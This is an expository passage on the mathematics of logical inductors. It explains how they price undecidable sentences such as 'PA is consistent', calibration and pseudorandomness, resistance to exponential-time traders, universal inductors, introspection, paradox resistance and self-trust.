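The trade has the same result as buying φ for 25 cents if ψ is true, and no effect if ψ is false. If a trader exploited the conditional prices, a version of it, adjusted for early days when the prices are incoherent, would exploit the original ones.

Copying the trades involves dividing by the price of ψ, so that price must stay away from 0. Non-dogmatism ensures this in the limit for a single axiom consistent with Γ. Uniform non-dogmatism does the same for a growing list of axioms, where ψ is the conjunction of those added so far.

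### The case of "PA is consistent"

The sentence "PA is consistent" means that no proof from the axioms of PA ends in a contradiction. If PA is consistent, it cannot prove this sentence. This is Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, which *Logic, Computability, and Incompleteness* covers in its chapter on the unprovability of consistency. PA doesn't refute the sentence either, assuming that PA's theorems are true of the ordinary whole numbers. The price of "PA is consistent" therefore converges to a limit strictly between 0 and 1.

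For each particular n, PA can prove, by checking a finite number of possible proofs, that no proof of at most n symbols ends in a contradiction. Each of these bounded claims therefore has a limit price of 1, and the inductor learns to price them close to 1 in a timely manner. But if "PA is consistent" has a limit price of, say, 0.7, then PA is inconsistent in worlds with a total probability of 0.3, even though every bounded claim is true in those worlds.

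In those worlds, the supposed proof of a contradiction has a length greater than every ordinary number. Logicians call such lengths non-standard numbers. The axioms of PA do not exclude them, and the deductive process never produces evidence against them.

The same gap appears when a program never halts but PA can't prove it. The price of "the program halts" stays above 0 forever, while the price of "the program halts within a trillion steps" goes to 0.

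### Requiring belief in true universal sentences

Perhaps a good reasoner should become certain of a general claim after seeing enough instances. *Probabilities on Sentences in an Expressive Logic* (Hutter, Ng and colleagues, 2012) works out what this would require. In the paper, a probability assignment confirms "for all x, φ(x)" if the probability of that sentence, given its first n instances, goes to 1 as n grows. This conditional probability is the probability of the universal sentence divided by the probability that the first n instances all hold. If the universal sentence has probability 0.2 and the probability that the first n instances all hold falls towards 0.2, the ratio goes to 1. If the latter probability falls only to 0.5, the ratio never exceeds 0.4.

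Instances can confirm a universal sentence only if the sentence has a positive probability, equal to the limit for its instances taken together. The Gaifman condition requires this equality. A logical inductor for PA doesn't satisfy it, since the bounded consistency claims taken together have a limit of 1, while "PA is consistent" has a limit below 1.

Hutter and colleagues prove that assignments with the required properties exist. They use only models in which every false universal sentence has a counterexample that the language can name. In arithmetic, this excludes models where the only counterexamples are non-standard numbers. They list every sentence that is true in some such model, choose one model for each sentence, and give the ith model a weight of 1/(i(i+1)), so that the weights add up to 1. The resulting assignment can confirm every universal sentence that holds in at least one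 permitted model.

Hutter and colleagues show that a probability assignment that satisfies the Gaifman condition can't give positive probability to every satisfiable sentence, so it can't be non-dogmatic in the way that a logical inductor is. In PA, for example, the condition would force "PA is consistent" to have probability 1, because for every length n, the claim that PA has no proof of a contradiction shorter than n has probability 1. "PA is inconsistent" would then have probability 0, although PA never refutes it.

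There is also a conflict with computability, which Will Sawin and Abram Demski found at a July 2013 workshop of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). MIRI's *New report* (2014) announced the release of their proof, which concerns two kinds of sentence. A Π1 sentence has the form "for every n, ...", where a computer can check each instance. Goldbach's conjecture and "PA is consistent" are examples. A Π2 sentence has the form "for every n there is an m such that ...", where a computer can check any given pair of n and m. The twin prime conjecture is an example, because it amounts to the claim that for every n there is a pair of twin primes above n.

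Sawin and Demski proved that if computable probabilities satisfy some plausible coherence properties and converge to 1 on all true Π1 sentences, then they converge to arbitrarily low values on some short true Π2 sentences.

Some true Π2 sentences must end up with low probabilities. If a Π2 sentence is false, there is some n for which no m works. The claim that no m works for that n is a true Π1 sentence, so its probability goes to 1 and the probability of the false Π2 sentence goes to 0. If every true Π2 sentence had a limit above 1%, a program could guess "true" whenever the current probability was above 0.5% and "false" otherwise, and its guesses for every Π2 sentence would eventually settle on the right answer. It is a theorem of computability theory that no program can do this, and the same reasoning works for any other threshold in place of 1%.

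The Gaifman condition, by contrast, would give every true Π2 sentence of arithmetic probability 1, because a calculation can verify each instance "there is an m". So no computable process can converge to such an assignment for arithmetic, and the proposal by Hutter's group therefore has no computable approximation.

### Caution or defect

These results support keeping a logical inductor uncertain about sentences that are never proved or refuted. A coherent, computable process that became certain of every true Π1 sentence would also become nearly certain that some true Π2 sentences were false. Certainty that PA is consistent would also interfere with conditioning. If PA is consistent, adding "PA is inconsistent" as an axiom gives another consistent theory, but nobody could condition on that axiom if its price had gone to 0. The bounded consistency claim is enough to predict that a search of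 any fixed length won't find a contradiction.

The objection is stronger when it is about how far the limit price falls below 1. Non-dogmatism would allow "PA is consistent" to settle at 0.999, which most people would accept as reasonable caution. But Garrabrant and colleagues note that their theorem on bounded claims doesn't guarantee a particularly high limit price. A limit of 0.02 would mean assigning inconsistency a far higher probability than consistency, despite near-certainty about every bounded claim, which is hard to defend as caution.

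Conditioning on "PA is consistent" would send that sentence's price to 1, but someone would have to choose the axiom for reasons that don't come from the inductor's prices. The enlarged theory can't prove its own consistency either, so the same question would arise for that theory. The theorems give good reasons to avoid certainty here, but no useful lower bound on the inductor's confidence.

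## Frequencies and calibration when facts look random

A computation can be guaranteed to settle a claim eventually even when nobody knows a fast way to guess the answer. Garrabrant and colleagues' main example uses the digits of π at positions given by the Ackermann function, which grows extremely fast. In its usual version, Ack(1,1) is 3, Ack(2,2) is 7 and Ack(3,3) is 61, but the number of digits in Ack(4,4) itself has more than 10^19,000 digits. Let φ_n be the claim that digit number Ack(n,n) of π is a 7. The first three claims are false, and no physical computer could check the fourth by any known method.

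PA can still prove or refute every φ_n, since a long enough calculation produces the digit, so the limit price of each claim is 0 or 1. On day n, when that calculation has barely begun, most people would price φ_n at 10 cents. A logical inductor's day-n price for φ_n also approaches 10 cents as n grows, provided that the digits are unpredictable in a sense that the 2016 paper defines precisely.

The example needs positions that grow this fast. A program can compute the nth digit of π in time polynomial in n, so it can list, for each n, whichever is true of "the nth digit is a 7" and "the nth digit is not a 7". That list is an efficiently computable sequence of theorems, and a logical inductor learns to price such theorems near 1 in a timely manner. The price of "the nth digit is a 7" on day n therefore ends up close to 0 or 1, and a trader could exploit a price that stayed at 10 cents.

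### Random relative to a market

The paper's definition of pseudorandomness uses weightings. A weighting gives each day i a weight w_i between 0 and 1, and the weights must add up to infinity. The simplest kind gives weight 1 to infinitely many days and 0 to the rest. Weights may also depend continuously on the prices so far, as a trader's orders do, and a program must be able to write out the rule for day n in polynomial time. For example, the weight on day i could be 0 when φ_i costs 50 cents or less, 1 when it costs more than 51 cents, and rise linearly in between.

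Let θ_i be 1 if Γ proves φ_i and 0 if Γ refutes it. The sequence is pseudorandom with frequency p if, for every weighting of this kind,

(sum over i ≤ n of w_i × θ_i) / (sum over i ≤ n of w_i)

converges to p. In other words, no efficient rule can pick out sentences that are true more often or less often than the rest. If the digit were a 7 for 12% of even n, the weighting that selects even days would reveal it, and the sequence would not be pseudorandom with frequency 10%.

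The rules may use prices because the market's algorithm can run for much longer than polynomial time, so its prices could contain information about the digits that no polynomial-time program could work out alone. A sequence of independent coin tosses, each with probability p of heads, passes the test with probability 1, meaning it is pseudorandom with frequency p.

Garrabrant and colleagues prove that if an efficiently computable sequence of decidable sentences is pseudorandom with frequency p, then P_n(φ_n) converges to p. The result on theorems is the special case p = 1, because every theorem has truth value 1 and so any weighted average of their truth values is also 1.

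### Buying tickets below their average value

Suppose p is 10% but the price of φ_n on day n falls below 6 cents infinitely often. The trader in the proof starts buying when the price is below 8 cents and reaches full strength at 6 cents. It holds at most one share in total of claims that may still be open. To find out which claims the deductive process has settled, it runs a check that may be slow, so on day n it stops the check after n steps. The check's answers are sometimes late but never wrong.

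The amounts that this trader buys are themselves a weighting. They lie between 0 and 1 and depend continuously on prices. They add up to infinity because every claim eventually resolves and makes room for another purchase. By the definition of pseudorandomness, then, about 10% of the trader's own shares must pay out. Once that fraction stays above 9%, a trader that has bought S shares has paid at most 0.08 × S dollars, and in every plausible world its shares are worth at least 0.09 × S − 1 dollars. (The dollar subtracted allows for the share that may still be open.) Its worth is at least

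0.01 × S − 1

dollars, which comes to $99 after 10,000 shares and grows without limit. A trader that sells deals with prices that are too high.

With Ackermann digits, the wait between one purchase and the next may be unimaginably long, but the trader still exploits the market.

### What the 10 cents depends on

Nobody has proved that the Ackermann digits of π are pseudorandom, so the 10% price is a conditional result. Proving that the ten digits occur equally often in π would not be enough, because the Ackermann positions are so sparse that the digits there could all be 7s without changing each digit's overall frequency.

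Even without the assumption, the prices are constrained. For each n, exactly one of the ten claims "the digit is 0" to "the digit is 9" is true, and Garrabrant and colleagues prove that the prices of these ten claims on day n add up to nearly $1 for large n. That constraint alone would allow a price of 91 cents for one digit and 1 cent for each of the others.

If the assumption failed because of a simple pattern, a logical inductor would learn the pattern. For example, if φ_n were true for every even n, the even-numbered claims would form an efficient sequence of theorems and their prices on day n would approach 1. The 10-cent price comes from the absence of any usable pattern. Once the calculation produces the digit, the price of φ_n moves to 1 if the digit is a 7 and to 0 otherwise.

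### Calibration without a guarantee of convergence

A forecaster is well calibrated if about 80% of the claims it prices near 80 cents are true, and likewise for other prices. Logical inductors satisfy a property called recurring calibration, which applies to an efficiently computable sequence of decidable sentences and a range of prices from a to b. The nth sentence is weighted by whether its price on day n falls inside the range, with the weight tapering to 0 at the edges. If these weights add up to infinity and the running frequency of truth among the weighted sentences converges, the limit lies between a and b. If the frequency doesn't converge, it still has a limit point between a and b, meaning a value that it comes arbitrarily close to infinitely often.

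Calibration is easy to fake. Suppose a forecaster prices 100 claims at 80 cents and only 70 are true. If it then gives the same price to 50 claims it knows are true, its record rises to 120 out of 150, exactly 80%.

A stronger property, recurring unbiasedness, makes this trick harder. For any weighting of the kind used to define pseudorandomness, the paper's measure of bias after n days is

(sum over i ≤ n of w_i × (P_i(φ_i) − θ_i)) / (sum over i ≤ n of w_i).

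Garrabrant and colleagues prove that 0 is a limit point of this average, so if the average converges, it converges to 0. If an efficient rule can identify the claims the forecaster used as padding, a weighting can select only those claims. The bias on them would always be −20 cents, which the theorem rules out.

Having 0 as a limit point is much weaker than converging to 0. A running average that swings for ever between −40 and +40 cents does not converge, but 0 is still a limit point if the average passes through 0 in small enough steps on each swing.

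### Clusters that share one truth value

The 2016 paper constructs a sequence on which this happens. It groups the sentences into clusters of 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and so on. Every sentence in the kth cluster claims that digit number Ack(k,k) of π is even. A reasoner that can't predict the parity of these digits should price every late sentence at 50 cents.

Suppose the first six clusters turn out true, false, true, false, false and true. The last column of the table shows the average error of a forecaster that has said 50% every time.

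| Cluster | Sentences in it | All true or all false | True so far | Running frequency | Average error, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | True | 1 of 1 | 100% | −50.0 |
| 2 | 10 | False | 1 of 11 | 9.1% | +40.9 |
| 3 | 100 | True | 101 of 111 | 91.0% | −41.0 |
| 4 | 1,000 | False | 101 of 1,111 | 9.1% | +40.9 |
| 5 | 10,000 | False | 101 of 11,111 | 0.9% | +49.1 |
| 6 | 100,000 | True | 100,101 of 111,111 | 90.1% | −40.1 |

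Each cluster contains about nine-tenths of all the sentences up to its end, so the frequency at that point is always above 90% or below 10%. It passes through 50% only when a cluster reverses the one before. In this run, the frequency is between 40% and 60% on about 9,270 of the 111,111 days, or 8%. On the other days the forecaster looks badly calibrated, even though it made the best available forecast every time. It was in effect predicting only six independent facts, one of which appears 100,000 times in the full record.

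Garrabrant and colleagues explain that judging each forecast conditional on the truth values of the earlier sentences doesn't help much here. The goal is the unconditional price of φ_n, and recovering it from conditional prices would require combining 2^(n−1) cases, one for each way the earlier sentences could turn out. On day 101 that is about 10^30 cases, and small errors in all of them would make the total useless.

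### When earlier answers arrive in time

The forecaster has trouble with clusters because it must price a whole cluster before learning anything about it. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that the bias converges to 0 on days that are far enough apart. Their condition uses a deferral function f, which assigns to each n a later day f(n) and can be computed in time polynomial in f(n). The function must be increasing, and the weighting may give positive weight only to days f(1), f(2), f(3) and so on. A program must also be able to decide the sentence from day f(n) within a constant multiple of f(n+1) steps.

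Suppose that deciding φ_n takes 2^n steps. The days 2, 4, 16, 65,536 and so on, where each is 2 to the power of the one before, meet the condition. By day 65,536, for instance, there has been time for the 65,536 steps needed to decide φ_16. The bias over these days goes to 0, even if the average over the days between them does not.

The trader in this proof buys shares of a sentence on one selected day and sells them on the next, without waiting for the deductive process to settle the sentence. It can sell this early because a polynomial-time program can work out the answer by then, and the inductor must already have learned to price the sentence close to 0 or 1. The trader starts with a dollar and always stakes a small fraction of its current wealth, so it can't lose more than that dollar. For example, if it has $100 and the fraction is 5%, it buys five shares on a day with weight 1. At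 40 cents each they cost $2, and it later sells them for close to $5 or for almost nothing.

If the prices are too low on average, these gains compound. At a fraction of 5%, whenever the average error so far exceeds 15 cents, the trader's wealth is at least a fixed multiple of e^(0.0025 × W), where W is the total weight so far. When W is 4,000, the exponential factor is about 22,000. An error of that size therefore can't keep recurring, and the same argument rules out smaller recurring errors if the trader uses smaller stakes.

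A related predictor shows how much depends on when answers arrive. Kusum (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles*, studies a relative of the universal semimeasure that relies on an oracle no program can compute. This predictor receives each bit before forecasting the next. Kusum proves that its weighted average error converges to 0 on every sequence of bits, provided the weights are a computable function of the forecast and add up to infinity. Clusters could not mislead it in the same way, because it could infer the rest of a cluster from the first bit.

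Most research on online learning assumes that answers arrive immediately, according to *Asymptotic Convergence in Online Learning with Unbounded Delays* (2016). The paper studies learners whose answers can arrive arbitrarily late. It proves convergence in the limit but does not give a regret bound, which would limit a learner's losses by a given day.

### One observation per cluster

The feedback theorem leaves out most of the sentences in each cluster, and the theorem on pseudorandom sequences doesn't apply to clusters because their frequency of truth never settles. Garrabrant and colleagues obtain the 50% price for every late sentence by testing pseudorandomness with fewer weightings. For a deferral function f, they call a weighting f-patient if a single constant C limits its total weight between day n and day f(n) for every n.

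If f grows fast enough, the digit behind φ_n's cluster can be computed before time f(n). A patient weighting can then give a total weight of at most C to a whole cluster, however many sentences it contains. If C is 1, it could give each sentence in the cluster of 1,000 a weight of 0.001. When each of the six clusters above counts once in this way, the running frequencies are 100%, 50%, 67%, 50%, 40% and 50%. As more clusters are added, this average behaves like the proportion of heads in a series of coin tosses, and it converges to 50% if the parities of the digits are unpredictable.

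The paper proves that if some deferral function f exists for which every efficient f-patient weighting gives a frequency of p, then P_n(φ_n) converges to p. The price for clusters therefore converges to 50 cents if the unproved assumption about π is true.

Suppose the market priced every sentence at 40 cents. A trader that bought one share a day would be down $4,343.40 after the fifth cluster in the table, and later false clusters could cost it more and more, so its losses might have no limit. A patient trader buys one share's worth in each cluster and waits for the answer. Over the six clusters it gains 60 cents three times and loses 40 cents three times, so it ends 60 cents ahead, and it continues to average a profit of 10 cents per cluster indefinitely.

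The theorem also allows the frequency to change from day to day, as long as an efficient rule, which may use prices, can compute it. For example, suppose a slow program outputs 2 on 60% of the inputs for which a fast program outputs 17, and on 20% of other inputs. If nothing else efficient helps to predict the slow program, the price of "the output on input n is 2" will approach 60 cents on inputs where the fast program outputs 17 and 20 cents on the rest.

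An inductor can thus price clusters correctly and still have a badly calibrated record, because no efficient trader can profit from that record. In 2016 slides on the work of Garrabrant and colleagues, Andrew Critch listed calibration among the properties that a gambler needs less than one might think to avoid exploitation. He wrote that so far it seemed necessary only for sequences of logical bets "settled sufficiently quickly", and that the question was under active research.

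### Averages, single claims and finite stretches

Pricing errors can cancel in an average. If an inductor priced half of a sequence 30 cents too high and the other half 30 cents too low, its overall bias would be 0. The theorems rule this out if an efficient weighting can separate the two halves, because the bias on each half would stay at 30 cents. They also rule out large errors in the same direction on days 10, 100, 1,000 and so on. Such rare errors would barely affect the overall average, but a program can easily pick out those days.

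The calibration theorems put no limit on how long early errors can last. If prices are 40 cents too high for the first 1,000 days and unbiased after that, the average error after a million days is 0.04 cents. If prices were too high for the first trillion days instead, the average error would still approach zero in the long run.

The results on pseudorandom sequences are stronger in one respect, because they apply to the price of every sufficiently late sentence and not just to an average. But like the result on theorems, they give no date by which prices must converge, so a price of 60 cents for the millionth Ackermann claim on day one million would contradict none of them. Learning whether the digit was a 7 wouldn't help to judge that price either, since a claim with a fair price of 10 cents should turn out true one time in ten.

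## What changes when the inductor runs far longer

Let φ_n be the claim that the 2^n-th digit of π is a 7. Every known way of finding that digit takes roughly 2^n steps or more, and no polynomial-time trader can run that long on day n. If these digits are unpredictable, the price of φ_n on day n is close to 0.1 for large n. By day 2^n, a polynomial-time program can compute the digit, so for large n the price on that day is close to 1 if the digit is a 7 and close to 0 if it isn't.

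A polynomial delay has no such effect. Garrabrant and colleagues point out that checking the nth sentence on day n is a fairly arbitrary choice. If φ_1, φ_2, φ_3, ... is an efficient sequence of theorems, then so are its even-numbered and odd-numbered members. The inductor learns both in a timely manner, so it eventually prices two new theorems a day close to 1. The same argument works for φ_1, φ_4, φ_9 and so on. Waiting until day n² to read the price of the nth sentence adds no new patterns to the guarantee, because a program that runs in time polynomial in n² also runs in time polynomial in n.

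### Resisting exponential-time traders

When the gaps between readings are much longer, a larger class of traders can't exploit the prices. Reading n consists of the prices on day 2^(2^n) and the theorems listed by that day. An exponential-time trader may take up to c × 2^(n^c) steps to write its order for reading n, where c is any constant. *Logical inductors contain logical inductors over other complexity classes* proves that no such trader exploits the sequence of readings if the original market is an ordinary logical inductor.

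The proof assumes that some exponential-time trader does exploit the readings, and builds a polynomial-time copy of it that trades in the original market. On day N, the copy works as follows:

1. It checks whether N has the form 2^(2^n). It can do this by halving. The number 65,536 takes 16 halvings to reach 1, and 16 takes 4, so day 65,536 is reading 4.
2. If N has that form, the copy runs the slow trader's program for reading n and places the same order. Where the order refers to a price at reading i, the copy refers to the price on day 2^(2^i).
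3. On all other days, it does nothing.

The copy is fast enough because 2^(n^c) is less than 2^(2^n) once n^c is less than 2^n. With c = 3, this holds from n = 10 onwards, since 10³ is 1,000 and 2^10 is 1,024. From then on, running the slow program takes at most 3N steps on day N. The few earlier readings may take longer, but a polynomial bound can allow for any finite number of exceptions.

On day 2^(2^n), the copy has the same shares and cash as the slow trader at reading n, and the same worlds are plausible. The copy's possible gains are therefore unbounded above.

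The proof sketch in the post doesn't cover the days between readings, when the copy's worth must also stay above some floor. The copy's worth is 0 until its first order on day 4. Between readings, its holdings don't change, but the list of theorems grows. New theorems can only remove plausible worlds, so the lowest plausible worth can't fall. Suppose the copy buys one share of φ at 30 cents and one of ψ at 40 cents on day 16, and places its next order on day 256. Its worth then ranges from −$0.70 to +$1.30. If "φ or ψ" enters the list on day 100, the range narrows to between +$0.30 and +$1.30. If "not ψ" then enters on day 200, its worth can only be +$0.30.

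The copy therefore exploits the original market in polynomial time, which contradicts the assumption that this market is a logical inductor.

### Other time bounds

The same proof works for other running times if the reading days meet two conditions. First, a program must be able to tell, in time polynomial in N, which reading (if any) falls on day N. Second, if reading n falls on day N, the slow traders' running time at reading n must be at most polynomial in N.

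If the traders may take only 2^(cn) steps, for example, readings on days 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on are enough, because 2^(cn) is the cth power of the day number, 2^n. A running time of 2^(n²) is too long for those days, because it is the nth power of 2^n and n, unlike c, keeps growing. Traders that take 2^(2^(n^c)) steps call for readings on days 2^(2^(2^n)), which begin with 16, 65,536 and 2^256.

No computable schedule for reading the inductor's prices prevents exploitation by traders with unlimited running time. The prices on the scheduled days still form a computable market, and a trader with unlimited running time can exploit any computable market.

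The converse of the theorem is false, because good prices on sparse days don't guarantee good prices on the days in between. Suppose we change a logical inductor by setting its price for "1+1=2" to 0 on every odd day. The prices on days 4, 16, 256 and so on stay the same, so exponential-time traders still can't exploit them. But the price of "1+1=2" now swings between 0 and nearly 1 forever, so the altered market isn't a logical inductor of any kind.

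A market that resists every exponential-time trader also resists every polynomial-time trader, because every polynomial-time trader is also an exponential-time trader.

### One process for every theory

*Universal Inductors* describes a market that can be used for different theories as well as different time bounds. A universal inductor is a computable sequence of probability distributions over infinite bit strings. Statements of the form "the nth bit is a 1" are the basic sentences, and the prices must form a logical inductor for a deductive process that never outputs anything. A later post, *What are Universal Inductors Again*, gives an explicit construction.

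A universal inductor's prices come from a true probability distribution every day, while LIA's may be incoherent on any given day. Once we match a theory's sentences to bits, conditioning works as it does for other inductors, so the same process yields one inductor for PA and another for ZFC. Reading either inductor's prices only on a sparse set of days gives an inductor that slower traders can't exploit. *Universal Inductors* presents these facts informally, without proofs.

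Two universal inductors can have different limits, P_∞ and P′_∞. The post also leaves open whether some ε > 0 always exists such that P′_∞(σ) > ε × P_∞(σ) for every finite string σ. If not, one limit could give some strings an arbitrarily small fraction of the probability that the other gives them.

### Waiting for the sixth reading

Suppose a computer could complete one market day per nanosecond. The readings would arrive after these times:

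| Reading | Day | Time taken |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 65,536 | 66 microseconds |
| 5 | 4.3 × 10^9 | 4.3 seconds |
| 6 | 1.8 × 10^19 | 585 years |
| 7 | 3.4 × 10^38 | 1.1 × 10^22 years |

These times are far too short for any real inductor, because each day takes more computation than the one before.

Even someone who waited 585 years would have no guarantee about the sixth reading, because the criterion doesn't constrain any particular reading. In the example with c = 3, the copy's running time doesn't fall below 3N steps until the tenth reading, on day 2^1024, a number with 309 digits.

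### What later days add

The prices can reflect more when the inductor runs for more days. By the sixth reading, the standard deductive process for PA has listed every theorem with a proof of up to 1.8 × 10^19 characters.

More traders also take part. On day n, LIA uses only the first n traders on its list, so trader 1,000 places no orders before day 1,000. It also starts with a weight of 2^(−1,000), so it must earn an enormous amount before its orders have much effect on prices. A trader that exploits a useful pattern may therefore need a very long time to correct the market's prices.

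Later days also allow patterns that take longer to write down, like the digits at positions 2^n. But if later prices are going to move in a consistent direction, an inductor can't leave that movement for later. Garrabrant and colleagues call this preemptive learning. For any efficiently computable sequence of sentences, they prove that

lim inf P_n(φ_n) = lim inf (highest price of φ_n on day n or later),

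where "lim inf" means the lowest value that a sequence keeps returning close to. Suppose that every φ_n eventually reaches at least 60 cents, if only for a day. Then the price of φ_n on day n can't stay at 50 cents for infinitely many n. Otherwise a trader could buy a share at 50 cents, wait for the price to reach 60, sell it, and start again with a later sentence. The mirror-image result says that if every φ_n eventually falls to 60 cents or lower, then its price on day n can't keep exceeding 60 cents by any fixed amount.

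Garrabrant and colleagues also prove that good prices persist. If an efficient program computes numbers p_1, p_2, p_3, ... and the gap between the limit price of φ_n and p_n shrinks to zero as n grows, then for large n the price of φ_n stays close to p_n on every day from n onwards. This rules out an inductor whose prices keep matching a pattern by day n, then depart from it for a while before returning.

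However long the inductor runs, the price of an independent sentence does not converge to 0 or 1. None of these theorems gives a day by which a price is close to its limit.

### Going straight to the limit

*No Constant Distribution Can be a Logical Inductor* shows that a market posting the limit prices every day would be exploitable, even though those prices are coherent and agree with every theorem. Nobody could run this market, because no program can compute all the limit prices, but the result shows that these two properties aren't enough to satisfy the logical induction criterion.

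Suppose again that b_1, b_2, b_3, ... stand for yes-or-no observations that Γ leaves completely open. There are two possible strings of length 1, four of length 2, and so on. A trader goes through the strings in order, one per day. Each day it sells its shares from the day before and spends at most a dollar on the next string. Because prices never change, it always gets its money back, and its worth never falls below −$1.

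The prices of the 1,024 strings of length 10 add up to $1, so at least one string costs no more than 1/1,024 of a dollar. The trader reaches that string by day 2,046 and can buy 1,024 shares with its dollar. In a plausible world where the string is correct, the trader's net worth is then at least $1,023. With strings of length 20, its net worth exceeds $1 million at some point. The trader exploits the market even though it always sells its shares before finding out whether they pay.

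The trader's floor of −$1 holds only if it can sell a string the next day for the price it paid. In an actual inductor, the price may fall before the trader sells.

*No Constant Distribution Can be a Logical Inductor* takes the result as a sign that the criterion is too strong, arguing that it constrains how traders behave on the way to the limit as well as the limit itself. The example also relies on worlds that no finite program can describe. If a program could list a world's observations, uniform non-dogmatism would keep the prices of all their opening strings above some ε, which would limit the trader's profits in that world.

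The post suggests two weaker definitions of exploitation. One would ignore profits that occur only in a set of worlds with total probability 0. The other would require a trader's worth to grow towards infinity and stay high, since the trader in the example is worth −$1 most of the time in the world where it does best. A commenter replied that the second change would not make constant prices acceptable, because a trader could buy and hold shares in longer and longer conjunctions, choosing each to be cheap enough that the trader can add at least one more share and keep its total spending below a dollar.

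### Prices for sentences about today's prices

An inductor for PA also prices sentences about its own prices. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that the prices of these sentences become accurate in a timely manner, a result they call introspection.

Let φ_1, φ_2, φ_3, ... be an efficiently computable sequence, and let ψ_n be the sentence "the price of φ_n on day n is between 60 and 80 cents". Choose a margin δ_n that an efficient program can compute and that shrinks to 0. The theorem gives a sequence of errors ε_n, also shrinking to 0, such that:

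- if the price of φ_n on day n is between 0.60 + δ_n and 0.80 − δ_n, then the price of ψ_n that day is above 1 − ε_n;
- if the price of φ_n on day n is below 0.60 − δ_n or above 0.80 + δ_n, then the price of ψ_n that day is below ε_n.

The bounds can also vary from day to day and depend continuously on prices. If the margin is 1 cent and φ_n costs 70 cents, ψ_n must cost almost a dollar once n is large enough. If φ_n costs 60.5 cents, the theorem doesn't constrain ψ_n's price.

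The margin comes from the continuity rule. A trader can buy ψ_n when it is too cheap and the price of φ_n is well inside the range. But the trader's order must shrink smoothly to zero as the price of φ_n nears the edge, so when that price is very close to 60 or 80 cents, the trader can't buy enough ψ_n to correct its price.

### "My price today is below p"

Accurate prices of this kind are possible even for self-referential sentences like the one behind the continuity rule. Fix a number p between 0 and 1, and let χ_n be a sentence that Γ proves equivalent to "the price of χ_n on day n is below p". Garrabrant and colleagues prove that the price of χ_n on day n converges to p, a property they call paradox resistance.

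Two simple traders show why. Take p = 0.80, and suppose first that the price is 70 cents or less on infinitely many days. One trader buys part of a share when the price falls below 75 cents, increasing to a full share at 70 cents or less. These prices are all below 80 cents, so every share it buys is in a true sentence. Each share costs less than 75 cents and will be worth a dollar once the deductive process settles the sentence, so the trader makes at least 25 cents per share. It never holds more than one unsettled share, so its possible loss stays below a dollar while its profits grow without limit.

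Suppose the price is 90 cents or more on infinitely many days. A second trader starts selling above 85 cents. Every sentence it sells is false, so it keeps at least 85 cents per share. Similar traders with thresholds closer to 80 cents rule out any other fixed distance from it, so the price must converge to 80 cents.

Each χ_n is still true if its day-n price falls slightly below 80 cents, and false otherwise. By recurring unbiasedness, the proportion of true sentences so far must keep returning close to 80%. The price is so close to 80 cents that no efficient trader can profit from guessing which side it is on.

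After day n, χ_n is an ordinary sentence about a finished calculation. Anyone with enough computing time can work out its day-n price exactly and check whether it is below 80 cents. The price of χ_n therefore eventually goes to $0 or $1, although it was close to 80 cents on day n.

### A stronger inductor beside a weaker one

A second inductor with slower traders can give the verdict on day n itself. *The set of Logical Inductors is not Convex* uses this to answer Sam Eisenstat's question of whether the average of two logical inductors over the same deductive process is always a logical inductor.

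Let P be any inductor for PA, and let φ_n be the sentence "P's price for φ_n on day n is below 50 cents." Let f(n) be the time needed to calculate that price. The second inductor, P′, cannot be exploited by any trader that runs in time polynomial in f(n). Such traders can calculate P's price on day n and check whether φ_n is true. So P′ prices φ_n close to $1 when it is true and close to $0 when it is false, while P prices it close to 50 cents either way.

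The average of the two prices is therefore close to 75 cents when φ_n is true and 25 cents when it is false. A fast trader who sees only the average can buy when it is near 75 cents and sell when it is near 25, making about 25 cents on each sentence. The average isn't a logical inductor, because a trader can tell from it whether φ_n is true even though it doesn't go all the way to 0 or 1.

### Today's price for a later price

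To compare a price with a later one, Garrabrant and colleagues define an expected value for any quantity X that Γ proves to be between 0 and 1. On day n, it is

E_n(X) = (1/n) × (sum over i from 0 to n − 1 of P_n("X > i/n")).

On day 4, for example, the prices of "X > 0", "X > 1/4", "X > 1/2" and "X > 3/4" might be $1, 80 cents, 60 cents and 20 cents. The expected value is their average, 0.65. An average of prices always stays between 0 and 1, whereas the more familiar method of multiplying each possible value by its probability and adding the results could give more than 1, because on early days the probabilities could add up to more than 1.

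Now let X be the price of φ_n on a later day f(n), where f is a deferral function. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that

P_n(φ_n) − E_n("P_f(n)(φ_n)") → 0.

In words, the price today comes to equal today's expected value of the later price. They call this no expected net update.

Suppose instead that φ_n costs 60 cents today while the expected value of its price on day f(n) is 70 cents, and that a gap like this keeps recurring. A trader can buy a share of φ_n for 60 cents and sell a bet on the later price for 70 cents. It makes the bet by selling 1/n of a share of each sentence "P_f(n)(φ_n) > i/n". This leaves it with 10 cents in cash, and it keeps roughly that much whatever the price is on day f(n). If the price is 20 cents, the trader sells its share for 20 cents and owes about 20 cents on the bet. If the price is 95 cents, it receives 95 and owes about 95.

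A deferral function f can grow extremely fast, but f(n) must be computable in time polynomial in f(n) so that the trader can recognise day f(n) when it comes. Ackermann's function qualifies, so the theorem links the price on day n to the price on day Ack(n,n) for all large n.

A claim's later price can be far from its expected value today. The claim that digit number Ack(n,n) of π is a 7 might cost 10 cents today, with a later price of $1 if the digit is a 7 and $0 otherwise. The expected later price is 0.1 × $1 + 0.9 × $0, which is also 10 cents. More computation will almost certainly change this price, even though the expected change is zero.

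### Self-trust

A related theorem covers cases where the later price turns out to be high. Let 1(φ_n) be 1 if φ_n is true and 0 if it is false. Choose a threshold p_n and a small width δ_n, and let H_n be 0 if the price of φ_n on day f(n) is at most p_n, and 1 if it is at least p_n + δ_n, with a straight line in between. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that

E_n("1(φ_n) × H_n") ≳ p_n × E_n("H_n"),

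where ≳ means that any shortfall on the left shrinks to 0 as n grows. They call this self-trust. Roughly, given that the later price of φ_n will be above p, the probability of φ_n today is at least p.

Suppose φ_n costs 12 cents today, and today's prices imply a 10% chance that it will cost well over 95 cents on day f(n). A ticket that pays a dollar if φ_n is true and φ_n's price on day f(n) is that high must then cost at least about 9.5 cents today. So although φ_n looks unlikely now, most of its 12-cent price comes from cases where more computation would make it look likely.

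The inequality follows from a weighted version of no expected net update. For large n, this version lets us replace 1(φ_n) inside the expected value with the later price of φ_n, even when 1(φ_n) is multiplied by a weight such as H_n that depends continuously on later prices. H_n is positive only when the later price is above p_n, so the later price times H_n is always at least p_n × H_n.

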